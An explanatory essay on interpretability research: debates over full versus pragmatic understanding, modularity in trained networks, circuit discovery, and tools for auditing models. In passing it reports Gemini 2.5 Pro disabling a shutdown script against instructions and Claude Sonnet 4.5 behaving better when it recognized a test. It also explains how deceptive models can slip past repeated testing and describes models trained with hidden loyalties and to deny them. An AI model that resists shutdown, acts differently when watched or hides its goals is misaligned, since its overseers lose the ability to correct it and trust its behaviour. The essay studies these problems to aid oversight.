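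Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that the 8% figure may be flawed. If the vector also contained something related to misalignment, subtracting the vector might have caused the bad behavior instead of revealing it. They don't think this happened, but it's the same problem as formality contaminating a measure of honesty.

In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving math problems and had been told it would be shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The DeepMind team investigated by reading the model's written reasoning and didn't have to examine its activations. The reasoning suggested that the model was confused about which instruction took priority. When the team changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, the model always complied.

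Monitoring a model's written reasoning works only while the model writes down the reasoning that matters. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic's team gives this as one reason for its turn toward near-term safety work, since overseers who can't rely on written reasoning have a greater need for signals from inside the model.

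Nanda and colleagues think networks have some legible structure that drives their main behavior, plus a long tail of messy heuristics. They don't claim that reverse engineering is useless, but they're willing to leave the tail unexplained. They answer "Maybe?" to the objection that this is giving up, but say it doesn't mean giving up on making AI safe.

### Why some researchers still want the whole explanation

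*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, defends the older goal. In its analogy, programmers can look for a bug by printing a few values at a time, but they may be misled until they use a debugger to watch the program run. Understanding should also help with future models, because developers who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when a new model will break it.

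The OpenAI researcher says interpretability has made real progress. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behavior with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. OpenAI has since explained behaviors of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the newer circuits come from models trained to be sparse. The researcher also acknowledges that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding devised so far.

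In the comments on the essay, one reader argued that full understanding is unattainable because nobody could keep all the detail of a model in mind. Looking up only the relevant detail doesn't solve the problem, the reader added, because to be certain of even one answer you would have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model invalidates it. This is a serious objection to certainty, but a partial explanation can still make an answer more probable.

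Another worry is that researchers will pursue task scores at the expense of understanding. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) argues that if interpretability methods are judged against behavioral tests that take fewer resources, researchers will keep the methods that outperform those tests, whether or not the methods explain anything. Nanda and colleagues partly avoid this problem by allowing tasks that test understanding, such as finding a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model.

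Networks may also be more legible than pessimists have assumed. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) reports preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, which looked separately at what each neuron does when its value is positive and when it is negative. About 90% of these halves had one main function, and only 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, by contrast, Anthropic researchers had rated the median neuron of a small model at 0 out of 14 for interpretability. Cammarata calls his conclusion a working hypothesis. If it holds up, weak tools explain part of the field's poor record. But interpretable neurons aren't necessarily the best tool for oversight. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

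### Patients who don't have to pass

Medicine seems to support the pragmatists. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it relieved pain. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hopes that mechanistic interpretability will lead to an "MRI for AI", but AI Frontiers notes that a real MRI scan shows which regions of the brain are active during a task, without tracing thoughts neuron by neuron, and this is often useful enough.

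Doctors can rely on a treatment they don't fully understand because they can try it on thousands of similar patients and see who recovers. The patients usually have no reason to fake recovery, and nobody has selected them for looking healthy. AI models differ on both counts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved better when it recognized a test, and developers change or discard models that do badly on tests.

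Suppose 10% of the models that developers set out to build are deceptive, and a test catches 90% of deceptive models without ever failing an honest one. If a model passes on its first attempt, the chance that it is deceptive drops from 10% to about 1%. Now suppose developers adjust any model that fails and test it again, up to 20 times. In the worst case, the adjustments never remove the deception but give it a fresh 10% chance of escaping notice each time. The chance that a deceptive model eventually passes is then:

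1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

An auditor who hears only that the model eventually passed can lower the estimate from 10% to 9%. The earlier failures would have been far more informative, so auditors should ask about them.

Medicine has a few cases like this. A pilot who could lose a license over depression has a reason to hide it. Antibiotics leave behind the bacteria that resist them, so selection can defeat a treatment without any intention to deceive.

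The same pressure can spoil signals from inside a model. A reader of *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argued that using such signals rewards models that hide what the signals detect, and hoped that a full understanding would be harder to fool. The reader thought this would happen more slowly if developers chose between approaches by their scores than if they trained a model directly against the signal. Developers can also keep some tests out of these decisions. For now, internal signals may have an advantage over a model's answers, because companies already put great effort into making those answers *sound* friendly and honest.

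### Giving up on proving absence

Nanda once believed that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, he argues that, barring a breakthrough, neither interpretability nor behavioral testing is likely to provide them for AI far smarter than people. He recommends combining imperfect checks that fail in different ways. Two checks that each miss 10% of deceptive models would together miss only 1% if their errors were independent, but still 10% if both missed the same models. It's hard to measure how much the errors overlap, because that would require knowing which deceptive models had escaped detection.

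Overseeing a model without taking it apart means giving up the claim that nothing in it is deceptive. Overseers can report which signs of deception they looked for and how often their methods detected deception in models known to have it. They can't be very confident that this rate holds for a kind of deception they have never seen. A reading vector is especially limited because researchers have to think of a concept before they can write contrasting prompts for it.

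A complete inventory of parts might not support the stronger claim either. In *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*, one participant suggests that deception could be spread so widely through a model that no single part is deceptive. An auditor who checked every part separately might then find nothing wrong, but could still detect the deception using a signal taken from the whole model.

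## How modular trained networks are

Each of the three views rests on assumptions about how training organizes a network. Researchers have tested some of these assumptions by looking for modules in the weights, neurons and subspaces of trained networks. The results depend on which of these they examine and which abilities they try to separate.

### Groups of strongly connected neurons

To measure structural modularity, Filan and colleagues treated a network as a set of neurons joined by connections, each as strong as the size of its weight, ignoring the sign. They then looked for a division into groups with a low normalized cut, or n-cut. For each group, you divide the weight of the connections that leave it by the total connection weight of its neurons, and then you add up the results:

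n-cut = sum over all groups of (weight leaving the group / total weight of its neurons)

The total counts a connection inside the group twice, once for the neuron at each end.

Suppose neurons a and b in one layer connect to neurons c and d in the next. The connections a–c and b–d have a weight of 9, while a–d and b–c have a weight of 1. If a and c form one group and b and d the other, each group has a total weight of 20, of which 2 leaves the group:

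n-cut = 2/20 + 2/20 = 0.2

If all four connections have a weight of 5 instead, half of each group's weight leaves it:

n-cut = 10/20 + 10/20 = 1.0

The earlier example of two quantities stored in two neurons also has an n-cut of 1.0, although its directions are perfectly modular.

Filan and colleagues used a standard clustering algorithm to divide each network into 12 groups. Even a random network has some groups that are more tightly connected than others, because its weights are never all equal. So they shuffled the weights within each layer, 50 or 100 times, and checked whether the trained network had a lower n-cut than its shuffled copies.

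Small, simple networks that classified digits or items of clothing usually had a lower n-cut after training than before. They also tended to have a lower n-cut than their shuffled copies if they were trained with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons as the network learns. A mid-sized image classifier called VGG usually didn't have a lower n-cut than its shuffled copies unless training combined dropout with pruning, which deletes weak connections. But six larger classifiers, trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, each had a lower n-cut than 99 of their 100 shuffled copies.

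Even where the difference was reliable, it could be small. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), which this work superseded, divided each network into four groups. For clothing classifiers trained with dropout and pruning, the average n-cut was 1.73, compared with 2.01 for shuffled copies. This means that about 43% of an average group's connection weight led outside the group, compared with about 50% in the shuffled copies. The paper described its trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

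The grouping seems to come from learning. Among networks trained on random images with random labels, all those that memorized the labels became more clusterable than their shuffled copies, while most of those that failed to memorize them didn't. All these results are from 2020 and 2021 and concern image classifiers, so they are weak evidence about today's language models.

### Separate weights for the same job

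Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, identified modules by their function rather than by their connections. They froze a trained network's weights and trained a mask to keep as few of them as possible, setting the rest to zero, while preserving performance on one task. They treated the remaining weights as the network's module for that task.

They wanted to know whether networks use different weights for different functions, and whether they reuse the same weights when they need one function twice. To test reuse, they trained networks to add two separate pairs of numbers, a + b and c + d, giving only the last two digits of each answer. One set of adding weights could have handled both pairs. A recurrent network, which processes its input in steps and so could have added the pairs one after the other, scored as follows:

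| Weights kept | a + b correct | c + d correct |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
| Only those needed for a + b | 100% | 1% |
| All except those needed for a + b | 2% | 100% |

Guessing would score 1%, so the network had learned addition twice, in almost entirely separate weights. A network without recurrent connections gave a similar but less clear result. When Csordás and colleagues trained networks to either add or multiply the same pair of numbers, the two operations shared more weights in the first and last layers than in the layers between. They concluded that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on whether the operations are alike.

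This is a double dissociation between two uses of a single ability. Someone who saw only the scores might give the two sets of weights different names, even though both do the same thing. Deleting one adder would also leave a working copy in the network.

Masks can also miss part of an ability. Csordás and colleagues took networks that could solve both easy and hard versions of problems such as sorting numbers, and learned masks using only the easy ones. The remaining weights did worse on the hard problems, although the same rules applied to both. The networks evidently used some extra weights for hard cases, and an overseer who located the skill with easy examples would miss those weights.

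Training produces specialized weights. In networks that sorted small photographs into ten classes, removing the weights used only for one class greatly reduced accuracy on that class and barely affected the others. Networks without the airplane weights tended to misclassify airplanes as birds or ships, which also appear against blue backgrounds.

### Subspaces that come apart

Saha and colleagues test for their three levels of modularity by learning a map that converts an activation into three blocks of numbers, one for function A, one for function B and a residual for everything else. At the unit level, the map can only reorder the neurons. At the orthogonal level, it can rotate the activation space. At the linear level, it can be any reversible linear map that doesn't stretch some directions far more than others. Each level includes the stricter ones as special cases.

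The linear level matters when two functions lie along directions that aren't at right angles. Suppose a network stores A along (1, 0) and B along (0.6, 0.8). If A is 4 and B is 5, the two neurons hold 7 and 4. A linear map can recover both quantities:

A = neuron 1 − 0.75 × neuron 2 = 4

B = 1.25 × neuron 2 = 5

If you set B to zero and reverse the map, the neurons hold 4 and 0, and A is unchanged. A rotation can't do this because it keeps the two blocks at right angles. As the two directions get closer to parallel, the map has to stretch the space more to separate them, which also magnifies noise, so Saha and colleagues penalize extreme stretching.

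They ran their most direct tests on recurrent networks with 256 neurons. They trained the map together with two simple readouts, so that block A alone contained enough information for task A and block B alone enough for task B. Then they ran the network on new trials. At every step they applied the map, set one block to zero and reversed the map before letting the network continue. They scored the result with a double dissociation index:

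index = smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy − larger of the two unintended drops

If this is negative, the index is zero. In one task, the network saw moving, colored stimuli and had to judge either their motion or their color, depending on a cue. These are the average accuracies over ten networks, using the linear map:

| Block removed | Motion | Color |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
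| Motion | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Color | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Residual | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The intended drops are 36.4 and 31.4 percentage points and the unintended ones are 3.6 and 2.6, so the index is 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. Guessing scores 50%, so even a perfect dissociation would have given an index of only about 0.37. Reordering or rotating the neurons gave an index near zero, which means the two functions had separate subspaces that were not at right angles.

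Saha and colleagues also trained networks on 11 tasks at once and tried to separate two unrelated ones: responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus and choosing the stronger of two stimuli. Some networks used the nonlinear function softplus, whose output is never negative, and others used tanh, whose output stays between −1 and 1. Earlier research had found specialized groups of neurons in softplus networks but not in tanh networks.

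| Level | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh networks, searching for a better assignment of neurons to tasks raised the index only to 0.08, while subspaces gave a clear double dissociation. In the softplus networks, the linear map scored slightly lower than the rotation. Every rotation is a linear map, so the training doesn't always find the best linear map.

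For image and language models, Saha and colleagues relied on a different kind of evidence. They rendered photographs in the styles of various paintings and trained the map so that versions of the same photograph were close together in the content block and images in the same style were close together in the style block. They then found each test image's 99 nearest neighbors in each block. Style selectivity is the share of neighbors with the same style in the style block, divided by that share in the content block. Content selectivity is the equivalent for content. A score of 1 means no separation. Swin-Base, a transformer that classifies images, scored as follows:

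| Level | Style selectivity | Content selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Reordered neurons | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Rotation | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| Linear map | 16.1 | 5.3 |

Most of the other image models showed the same pattern. The main exception was ResNets, an older family of image classifiers. For ResNet-50, even the linear map gave scores of only about 1.2.

The researchers similarly separated grammar from meaning in three language models, using paraphrases and sentences with the same structure but different words. In the largest, GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), the meaning block under the linear map picked out a sentence with matching grammar only about 5% as often as the grammar block did. The grammar block picked out a paraphrase about 21% as often as the meaning block did. When the map could only reorder neurons, neither block had any advantage.

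These tests show that the information is separable, but not that the models use it separately. For example, Saha and colleagues didn't check whether a model could still recognize textures after removing the content block, though they suggest this as a next step. Their own results show why this check matters: in the networks that judged motion and color, the single direction that best predicted motion did so quite accurately, but removing it changed the networks' accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

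These results also don't amount to a modular decomposition. The method separates only two functions at a time and puts everything else in the residual. In the motion and color task, removing the residual lowered accuracy on both judgments by about 15 points, so the two modules didn't account for all of the network's performance.

### Could a flexible map create the modules it finds?

A linear map on 256 neurons has 65,536 adjustable numbers, so it might be flexible enough to split any network into two convenient blocks, even one that isn't modular.

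Saha and colleagues tested this objection in several ways. For each motion and color network, they generated 100 random maps that stretched the space by the same amounts as the learned map but in different directions. The average index fell from 0.26 to 0.0009. When they trained new maps on shuffled answers, the average was 0.01. Shuffling the content and style labels for Swin-Base brought both selectivity scores down to about 1.

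A harder test uses real functions that shouldn't be separable. Choosing the stronger of two stimuli is part of a longer task in which the stimuli arrive one after the other, so the network also has to remember the first. The best index for this pair in any setting tried was 0.05 in softplus networks and 0.00 in tanh networks. Another pair of tasks that share the same comparison scored equally low. In Swin-Base, the researchers also tried to separate the exact content of a digit image from the digit's category. The method failed, as it should, because anything that identifies the exact content also identifies the category.

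These controls answer the objection fairly well, since the map finds modules only when the activations contain something to separate. They don't show that the map's division into modules is the only good one. The map, like a reading vector, works only for functions researchers have thought of in advance.

### Language units in language models

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, looked for specialized units in language models using a method from brain imaging. Neuroscientists find the brain's language areas by comparing activity when people read sentences with activity when they read lists of made-up words. The researchers ran the same kind of test on language models, using 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words. Their units were the entries in the residual stream after each layer, of which Llama-3-8B has 131,072. They ablated the units that responded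 most strongly to sentences.

Removing 0.125% of the units, or about 160 in a model of that size, lowered scores on language tests by 0.8 standard deviations on average. Removing the same number of random units lowered them by 0.1. With 1% of its language units removed, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" with little more than repetitions of "fool", but it still produced the usual ending when random units were removed instead.

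The method worked less well for other abilities. Units chosen for their response to difficult arithmetic mattered specifically for hard math problems in only three of ten models, and units chosen for reasoning about other people's beliefs passed a similar test in only four. There was also no double dissociation with language. AlKhamissi and colleagues note that a model without its language units can't understand its input, so it fails every task presented in words.

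Later studies have looked for finer divisions. In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025), ablating neurons linked to verbs in Llama-3 changed 46.3% of part-of-speech tags, compared with 4.5% for random neurons. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues located the units that respond most to each of 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models (*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models*). Different types of agreement, such as between subject and verb or between "these" and a plural noun, relied on the same units. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) reports evidence that language models also integrate reasoning about other people's beliefs with working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words.

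In the broadest study so far, *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), Han, Andreas and colleagues tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks involving language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning or social reasoning. None of the models is a mixture of experts, so any specialization came from training.

For each task, the researchers wrote pairs of prompts that differ slightly but have different answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". They then scored every MLP neuron:

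score = (value on the original − value on the alternative) × effect on the answer of a small change in the neuron

A neuron scores highly only if it distinguishes the two prompts and the answer depends on it. The researchers kept the top 0.1% for each task, between about 1,300 and 2,500 neurons depending on the model. They measured overlap as the number of neurons two tasks share divided by the number that either uses. It averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. At those rates, two tasks with 2,000 top neurons each would share about 460 if they were in the same domain and about 120 if they weren't. Even within a domain, over three quarters of a task's top neurons don't appear on another task's list, so a domain looks more like a loose group of mechanisms than a single module.

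Han and colleagues then disrupted the top neurons for one task and tested the model on others. Accuracy fell by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Neurons disrupted | Other tasks in the same domain | Tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Three of the four domains dissociate from the rest in both directions, but the difference for social reasoning wasn't statistically significant. In one demonstration, Qwen2.5-32B answered a question about how heat changes a rubber band. It got the physics right but the grammar wrong without its language neurons, and the grammar right but the physics wrong without its physical reasoning neurons.

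Tasks in the same domain tend to use similar words, which could explain some of the overlap. To check this, the researchers grouped the tasks by the similarity of their prompts. These groups matched the four domains much less closely than the groups based on shared neurons did. They also analyzed the smallest version of GPT-2, which can do the language tasks but not the reasoning ones. In that model, the language tasks were separate from the rest, but the three kinds of reasoning were not separate from one another. The divisions among kinds of reasoning therefore seem to depend on the model being able to solve the problems.

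How the researchers disrupted the neurons matters a great deal for oversight. They gave each neuron the value it would have had on the alternative prompt, which pushes the model toward a wrong answer rather than just removing the neuron's contribution. When they instead set the neurons to their average values in Qwen2.5-32B, the drop within a domain shrank from 19.6 points to 6.2 for language and from 14.9 to 1.8 for physical reasoning. Other domains lost only about 0.6 points, so the damage was still selective, but the model kept most of the ability that someone editing it would have wanted to remove.

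Disrupting more neurons does more damage but is less selective. In the same model, disrupting the top 0.1% of neurons reduced performance by 18.3 points within a domain and 2.0 points elsewhere. Disrupting the top 5% reduced it by 43.0 points within a domain and 16.6 points elsewhere.

The language result seems to contradict AlKhamissi and colleagues, who found that losing the language units ruined performance on every task. The two groups were probably studying different parts of the model. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared sentences with non-words, which picks out whatever a model needs to process a sentence at all. Han and colleagues compared "the key" with "the keys", which picks out the neurons that help to choose between "is" and "are", and they calculated their scores only at the last token before the answer. Their language neurons therefore mostly help to produce the right form of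 a word, and a model can reason without that as long as it still understands the question.

### Which abilities come apart

The functional evidence looks like this when arranged by pairs of abilities:

| Abilities | Networks | Separate neurons? | Separate subspaces? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two unrelated tasks | Softplus recurrent | Yes | Yes |
| Two unrelated tasks | Tanh recurrent | No | Yes |
| Judging motion and judging color | Tanh recurrent | No | Yes, but skewed |
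| A task and a longer task that includes it | Both recurrent types | No | No |
| Content and style | Most image models tested | No | Yes, judged by retrieval |
| Grammar and meaning | Three small language models | No | Yes, judged by retrieval |
| Language, formal reasoning and physical reasoning | Six large language models | Partly | Not tested |

Broad abilities can use separate neurons, at least in large language models. Pairs of narrower abilities often share neurons but use separate subspaces, and pairs that rely on the same computation are not separate at either level. This comparison is inexact because the studies used different models and tests.

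Nobody in these studies tried to separate deception from honesty, or dangerous biology from the rest of biology. The two members of each pair probably share a lot of computation. For example, a model has to work out what a person believes both to deceive them and to explain something to them clearly. Deception and honest explanation may therefore show no double dissociation, like the task and the longer task that includes it.

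A targeted edit needs only a single dissociation, however, not a double one. Someone who wants to remove deception and keep honesty doesn't also need to be able to remove honesty and keep deception. The longer comparison task differed from the shorter one in requiring the network to remember the first stimulus. If a network handled that memory separately, removing it would impair the longer task and spare the shorter one. The index would still be zero, because anything that impaired the shorter task would also impair the longer one. A low score therefore doesn't show that a targeted edit is impossible.

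## Whether auditing by circuits assumes modules

Auditors usually pick one behavior and look for the circuit that produces it, without first asking whether the whole network is modular. A circuit needn't be a module, because its parts may interact with the rest of the network as much as with one another. But each step in finding a circuit relies on some assumption about how the network's parts relate.

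### How researchers find a circuit

Researchers begin by choosing a behavior and a set of inputs that call for it. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied copying, in which the model should predict D after a sequence of the form A B C D … A B C. At this stage, researchers assume that the model handles all the inputs in roughly the same way.

They then draw the model as a graph. The nodes are typically attention heads and MLPs, and an arrow joins two of them if the later one can read what the earlier one wrote to the residual stream. This makes sense only if heads and MLPs are suitable units, which is doubtful. Most methods also treat a component as equally relevant at every position in the text, which *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) tries to correct.

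The next step is activation patching, which takes three runs of the model. The first uses the original input, and the second uses an altered one, for example with E in place of D. In the third, researchers process the original input again but swap in one component's activation from the altered run. If the model becomes less likely to predict D, the answer depended on that component. Researchers can also do the reverse, restoring one original activation during the altered run to see whether the right answer comes back.

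The value that replaces the original activation matters a great deal. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked a small language model two-option questions about capital cities and set 12 selected neurons to zero. The model's preference for the right answer fell by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The same 12 neurons also mattered for rephrased questions and for new ones, so they looked like a circuit for knowing capitals. But replacing their values with values from other capital questions changed almost nothing. Their values were nearly the same whatever the question was, so although the model worked badly without these neurons, they probably carried no information about any particular capital.

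After measuring the effects, researchers prune the graph. The ACDC algorithm repeatedly removes the connections that matter least to the output, and faster methods estimate many effects at once. Both work well only if the effect of removing one connection is a good guide to its role. If two connections do the same job, removing either one alone has little effect. ACDC may then delete the one it tests first and keep the other, so the researcher won't learn that there were two.

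Finally, researchers run the circuit on new inputs while replacing the contributions of everything outside it, and check whether the behavior survives. Most studies make this test easier to pass by keeping every outgoing connection of each selected component instead of only the connections the algorithm chose. Makou and colleagues found that this can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. In *Position* (2026), Biderman, Khan and colleagues add that most circuit studies examine a single model, often at a single point in training. An auditor therefore can't assume that a published circuit will still exist in the model's next version.

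A circuit that passes the strict version of this test can produce the behavior on those inputs without further information from the rest of the model. Researchers test for this limited kind of separateness instead of assuming it, and the test doesn't require the rest of the network to be organized in any particular way.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph explains a single response instead of a whole task. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built these graphs from features rather than from heads and MLPs. They first trained a substitute for the MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, it has a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the outputs of the MLPs at that layer and later ones, whereas a sparse autoencoder's features reconstruct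 the activation they read.

Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a "replacement model". In tests on an 18-layer language model, the replacement's top prediction for the next token matched the original's only 50% of the time. For each prompt, the researchers therefore add "error nodes", which correct the transcoder's errors, and copy the attention patterns from the original model. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, though not necessarily by the same mechanism.

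With the attention patterns fixed, each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features, so researchers can calculate each contribution. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the explained behavior by 20%. Researchers then group similar features by hand.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the resulting graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features that favor naming a capital. The two paths combine to favor "Austin". A shortcut also leads directly from Dallas to Austin.

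The researchers tested this account on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the ones for naming a capital. Suppressing the "capital" features did the reverse. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

This is a double dissociation between two steps of a single answer, which is good evidence of functional modularity on this prompt. The researchers didn't have to assume modularity, since suppressing one group of features could have disturbed everything else. But they had to assume that the transcoder's features were meaningful units and that the active ones explained most of the answer.

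These assumptions often fail. Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs give them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. One reason is that the method copies the model's attention patterns without explaining why the model attends to one word rather than another. When Claude chose option B in a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed it using a feature that marks the correct option, but not how it identified that option as correct.

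Error nodes cause a different problem. When Ameisen and colleagues scrambled the capitals and spelling in a request for malware, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the features for refusal. The graphs also leave out inactive features, although a model's behavior may depend on a feature being suppressed. For example, Claude has features for being unable to answer, which other features switch off when it recognizes a name. To explain why it makes up an answer, researchers need to know what switched those features off.

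An auditor looking for hidden misbehavior may well encounter both unusual inputs and suppressed features. Researchers at several organizations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have since replicated and extended the method, according to Neuronpedia, an interpretability research website.

### When other components compensate

Researchers who remove a component often find that the rest of the network makes up for part of the loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed attention layers one at a time from a 7-billion-parameter model as it recalled facts. A later attention layer often contributed more, and some late MLPs that normally suppress the model's top answer suppressed it less. For the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of what the answer had lost.

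Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar compensation in models of several families and sizes. It was incomplete, varied a lot between prompts, and sometimes overshot the original effect.

Compensation could come from a backup that switches on after the damage, or from a counterweight that was there all along. Suppose component A adds 10 points to the score for some answer, and a later component B responds to A:

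| | A adds | B adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup, A intact | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Backup, A removed | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Counterweight, A intact | 10 | −7 | 3 |
| Counterweight, A removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In both cases, removing A lowers the total by 3 and raises B's contribution by 7. An auditor who recorded only these changes couldn't tell the cases apart, even though most of the support for the answer survives when B is a backup and none survives when B is a counterweight.

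Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that counterweights explain much of what looks like repair. They asked four models to judge statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. They then varied the strength of this signal in steps instead of just removing it. A backup should do nothing until enough of the signal is gone, while a counterweight should respond in proportion from the start. Of 81 later directions, 68 responded roughly in proportion, with 52 opposing the signal and 16 reinforcing it. They had selected directions that favor or suppress words such as "true" and "false", so the balance could be different elsewhere in these models.

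If they are right, compensation is less mysterious than it seemed, because auditors can look for counterweights in the undamaged model. Compensation is still a problem for circuit discovery, because a component with a small ablation effect may contribute a lot to the model's output, and an algorithm that prunes components by ablation effect may discard it.

### Several circuits for one behavior

Even without compensation, a behavior may not have a single circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to output 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute this:

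- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons, so the researchers could try every possible circuit. They found 85 that always gave the right answer when run alone. On average, each had about 536 valid interpretations as a series of logical steps, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations.

Larger networks had more explanations, but networks that learned several functions at once had fewer. A language model is large and does many things, so it's hard to say which effect would be stronger. Like Williams and colleagues, Méloux and colleagues question whether uniqueness matters if an explanation is useful.

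Makou and colleagues found a milder form of the problem in five language models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. They extracted 75 circuits for copying, some using common tokens and others using rare ones. The circuits for rare tokens were larger. The circuits looked specialized, but connections that appeared only in those for one kind of token also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most kinds of token recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeating the search on tokens of the same kind also produced different circuits. The method did find a difference in small networks trained to use two different rules, which shows that it can detect a real one.

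This kind of variety is a small problem for an auditor, who can repeat the search and report what most of the circuits share. Incompatible algorithms are more worrying. The two formulas above agree on every possible input, but two explanations of a language model may agree on every input the auditor tried and disagree on an important one the auditor didn't try.

Yavuz tested whether different subsets of one group of neurons could each change a model's answer. The company Goodfire had shown that removing 18 neurons from a model changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz set up similar questions for three smaller models and overwrote 12 neurons with their values from a simpler question, such as one whose answer is "Simba". He then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12. In one of the models, overwriting four neurons was enough to change the answer to the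 *Lion King* question. In 17 of the 28 cases where overwriting all 12 changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone.

These subsets were more common when the model was less sure of its answer, probably because the neurons' effects roughly add up. Suppose the right answer leads by 2.5 points and overwriting any one of six neurons cuts the lead by 1. Overwriting any three will change the answer, so there are 20 smallest sets. If the lead is 5.5, all six must be overwritten to change the answer. The separate subsets are therefore not necessarily backup circuits. Overwriting any one subset is enough to change the answer, but Yavuz didn't test whether each subset could produce it.

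### Components that many tasks share

A circuit can pass all the usual tests and still not be specific to its task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five language models. For each example they kept the 10% of units that mattered most, and they counted a unit as part of the task's circuit if it appeared in at least half of the examples. They did this once with heads and MLPs as the units and once with single neurons:

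| | Heads and MLPs | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Typical share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

The same larger units matter from one example to the next, but removing another task's circuit hurts performance on a task about as much as removing the task's own circuit. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLPs, which probably do work that almost any task requires. Neurons are much more specific to a task, which fits Han and colleagues' finding that tasks in different domains share few of them. But the important neurons change from example to example. Sparse autoencoder features didn't solve this in the one model Li and Subramani tried, where they behaved much like neurons.

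The results also depended on the search method. The researchers used two methods and measured overlap as Han and colleagues did, so identical circuits would score 1. For heads and MLPs, the circuits that the two methods found for the *same* task had an average overlap of 0.23. The circuits that one of the methods found for two *different* tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

An auditor who reports a "deception circuit" made of attention heads and MLPs may have found parts the model needs for nearly everything. If the circuit consists of neurons, it may cover only some of the ways the model deceives. The auditor can check for both problems by testing the circuit on many examples of deception and on unrelated tasks.

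### Whether auditing tools find hidden behavior

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models with known secrets to test whether auditing tools work in practice. Starting from Llama 3.3 70B, they trained each model to have one of 14 behaviors, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. They made four versions of each behavior by teaching it through either example conversations or documents describing a model that behaves that way, and then using either a weaker or a stronger method to train the model not to confess.

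An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model by chatting with it, usually with one extra tool, and finished with ten guesses. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used a second AI to write many varied pieces of text, which the model being audited then continued without the usual chat format. Giving the agent raw text completion without the second AI didn't help.

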